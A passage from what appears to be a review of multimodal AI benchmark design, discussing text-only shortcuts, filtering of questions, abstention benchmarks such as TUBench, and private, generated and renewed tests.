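Filtering a benchmark removes only the shortcuts that the models used for filtering can exploit. MMMU-Pro excluded questions that language models from 2024 could answer, but GPT-5.1 later scored far above chance on it without the images. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the same cycle in language tests as an "arms race". SWAG and HellaSwag were both filtered, and the first models scored 59% and 47% on them. Within a year or two, later models reached 86% and 93%, and designers responded with more aggressive filters.

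Benchmarks that use a new kind of question can still contain shortcuts. Several recent ones test whether a model declines to answer when the picture lacks the necessary evidence. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained a small classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the text. It was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD and 69% of the time on TUBench, two of these benchmarks. Pictures can also contain shortcuts. TUBench's designers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that received only the picture recognised these questions with more than 99% accuracy.

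He and Chen built a replacement from unedited photographs. They started with 30,386 questions and kept the 8,357 whose answerability was hardest to predict from the text. Of these, 4,066 were labeled unanswerable, but a second model confirmed only 926 after checking them against the photographs. Many of the hard-to-predict labels may have been wrong, as Phang and colleagues' results would suggest. The finished benchmark pairs the 926 with as many answerable questions, and the text-only classifier does no better on it than guessing. However, the filter and this final test both used the internal vectors of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems, and a different model might still find clues.

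The instructions can also be a cue. Three leading commercial models declined to answer only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when given only the question and the photograph, but identified 94.9% as unanswerable when prompted to judge whether the question was answerable.

### Losing knowledge worth testing

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing removes useful default knowledge, but their objection is about training data and applies less directly to tests. Deleting dishwashers of ordinary height from VSI-Bench doesn't change what a model has learned about their height. However, a test made up only of unusual objects would favour a model that doesn't use objects' usual sizes, even though relying on them is sensible when a picture is blurred. It would be better to keep both ordinary and unusual objects and report their scores separately.

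Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, letting them decline or ask when the context is insufficient, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets. Zero-shot testing has largely met the last recommendation, although developers can still train models on similar questions.

### Private, generated and renewed tests

Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, and they call for tests that are private or regularly updated. Keeping a test private keeps its questions and answers out of the training data, but the habits of the people or programs that wrote them can still get in. For example, their text-only model beat radiologists on the private part of ReXVQA after learning from the public part. Outsiders also can't stress-test a private benchmark, so its owner has to do it and publish the result.

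Programs can generate unlimited new test questions, which makes memorising individual answers useless, but templates produced the most learnable patterns in Brown and colleagues' comparison. To remove such patterns, a designer can correct the program instead of deleting its output. For example, dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so their size is predictable without the video. Choosing objects that vary more in size, such as ceiling lights (mean 71.8 cm, standard deviation 55.8 cm), would remove this shortcut without shrinking the test.

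Renewing a test can mean writing new questions or selecting from old ones. New examination papers, like the Spanish ones, come closest to ruling out leaked answers, although their difficulty varies from year to year and their style may stay the same. *MMGist* takes the easier route and combines 18 existing benchmarks. The text-only filter removed 40.7% of the questions, and a second filter removed those that models given the images nearly always got right, which left 8,831. This makes the test harder for current models, but the questions were already public, so filtering them can't undo any contamination.
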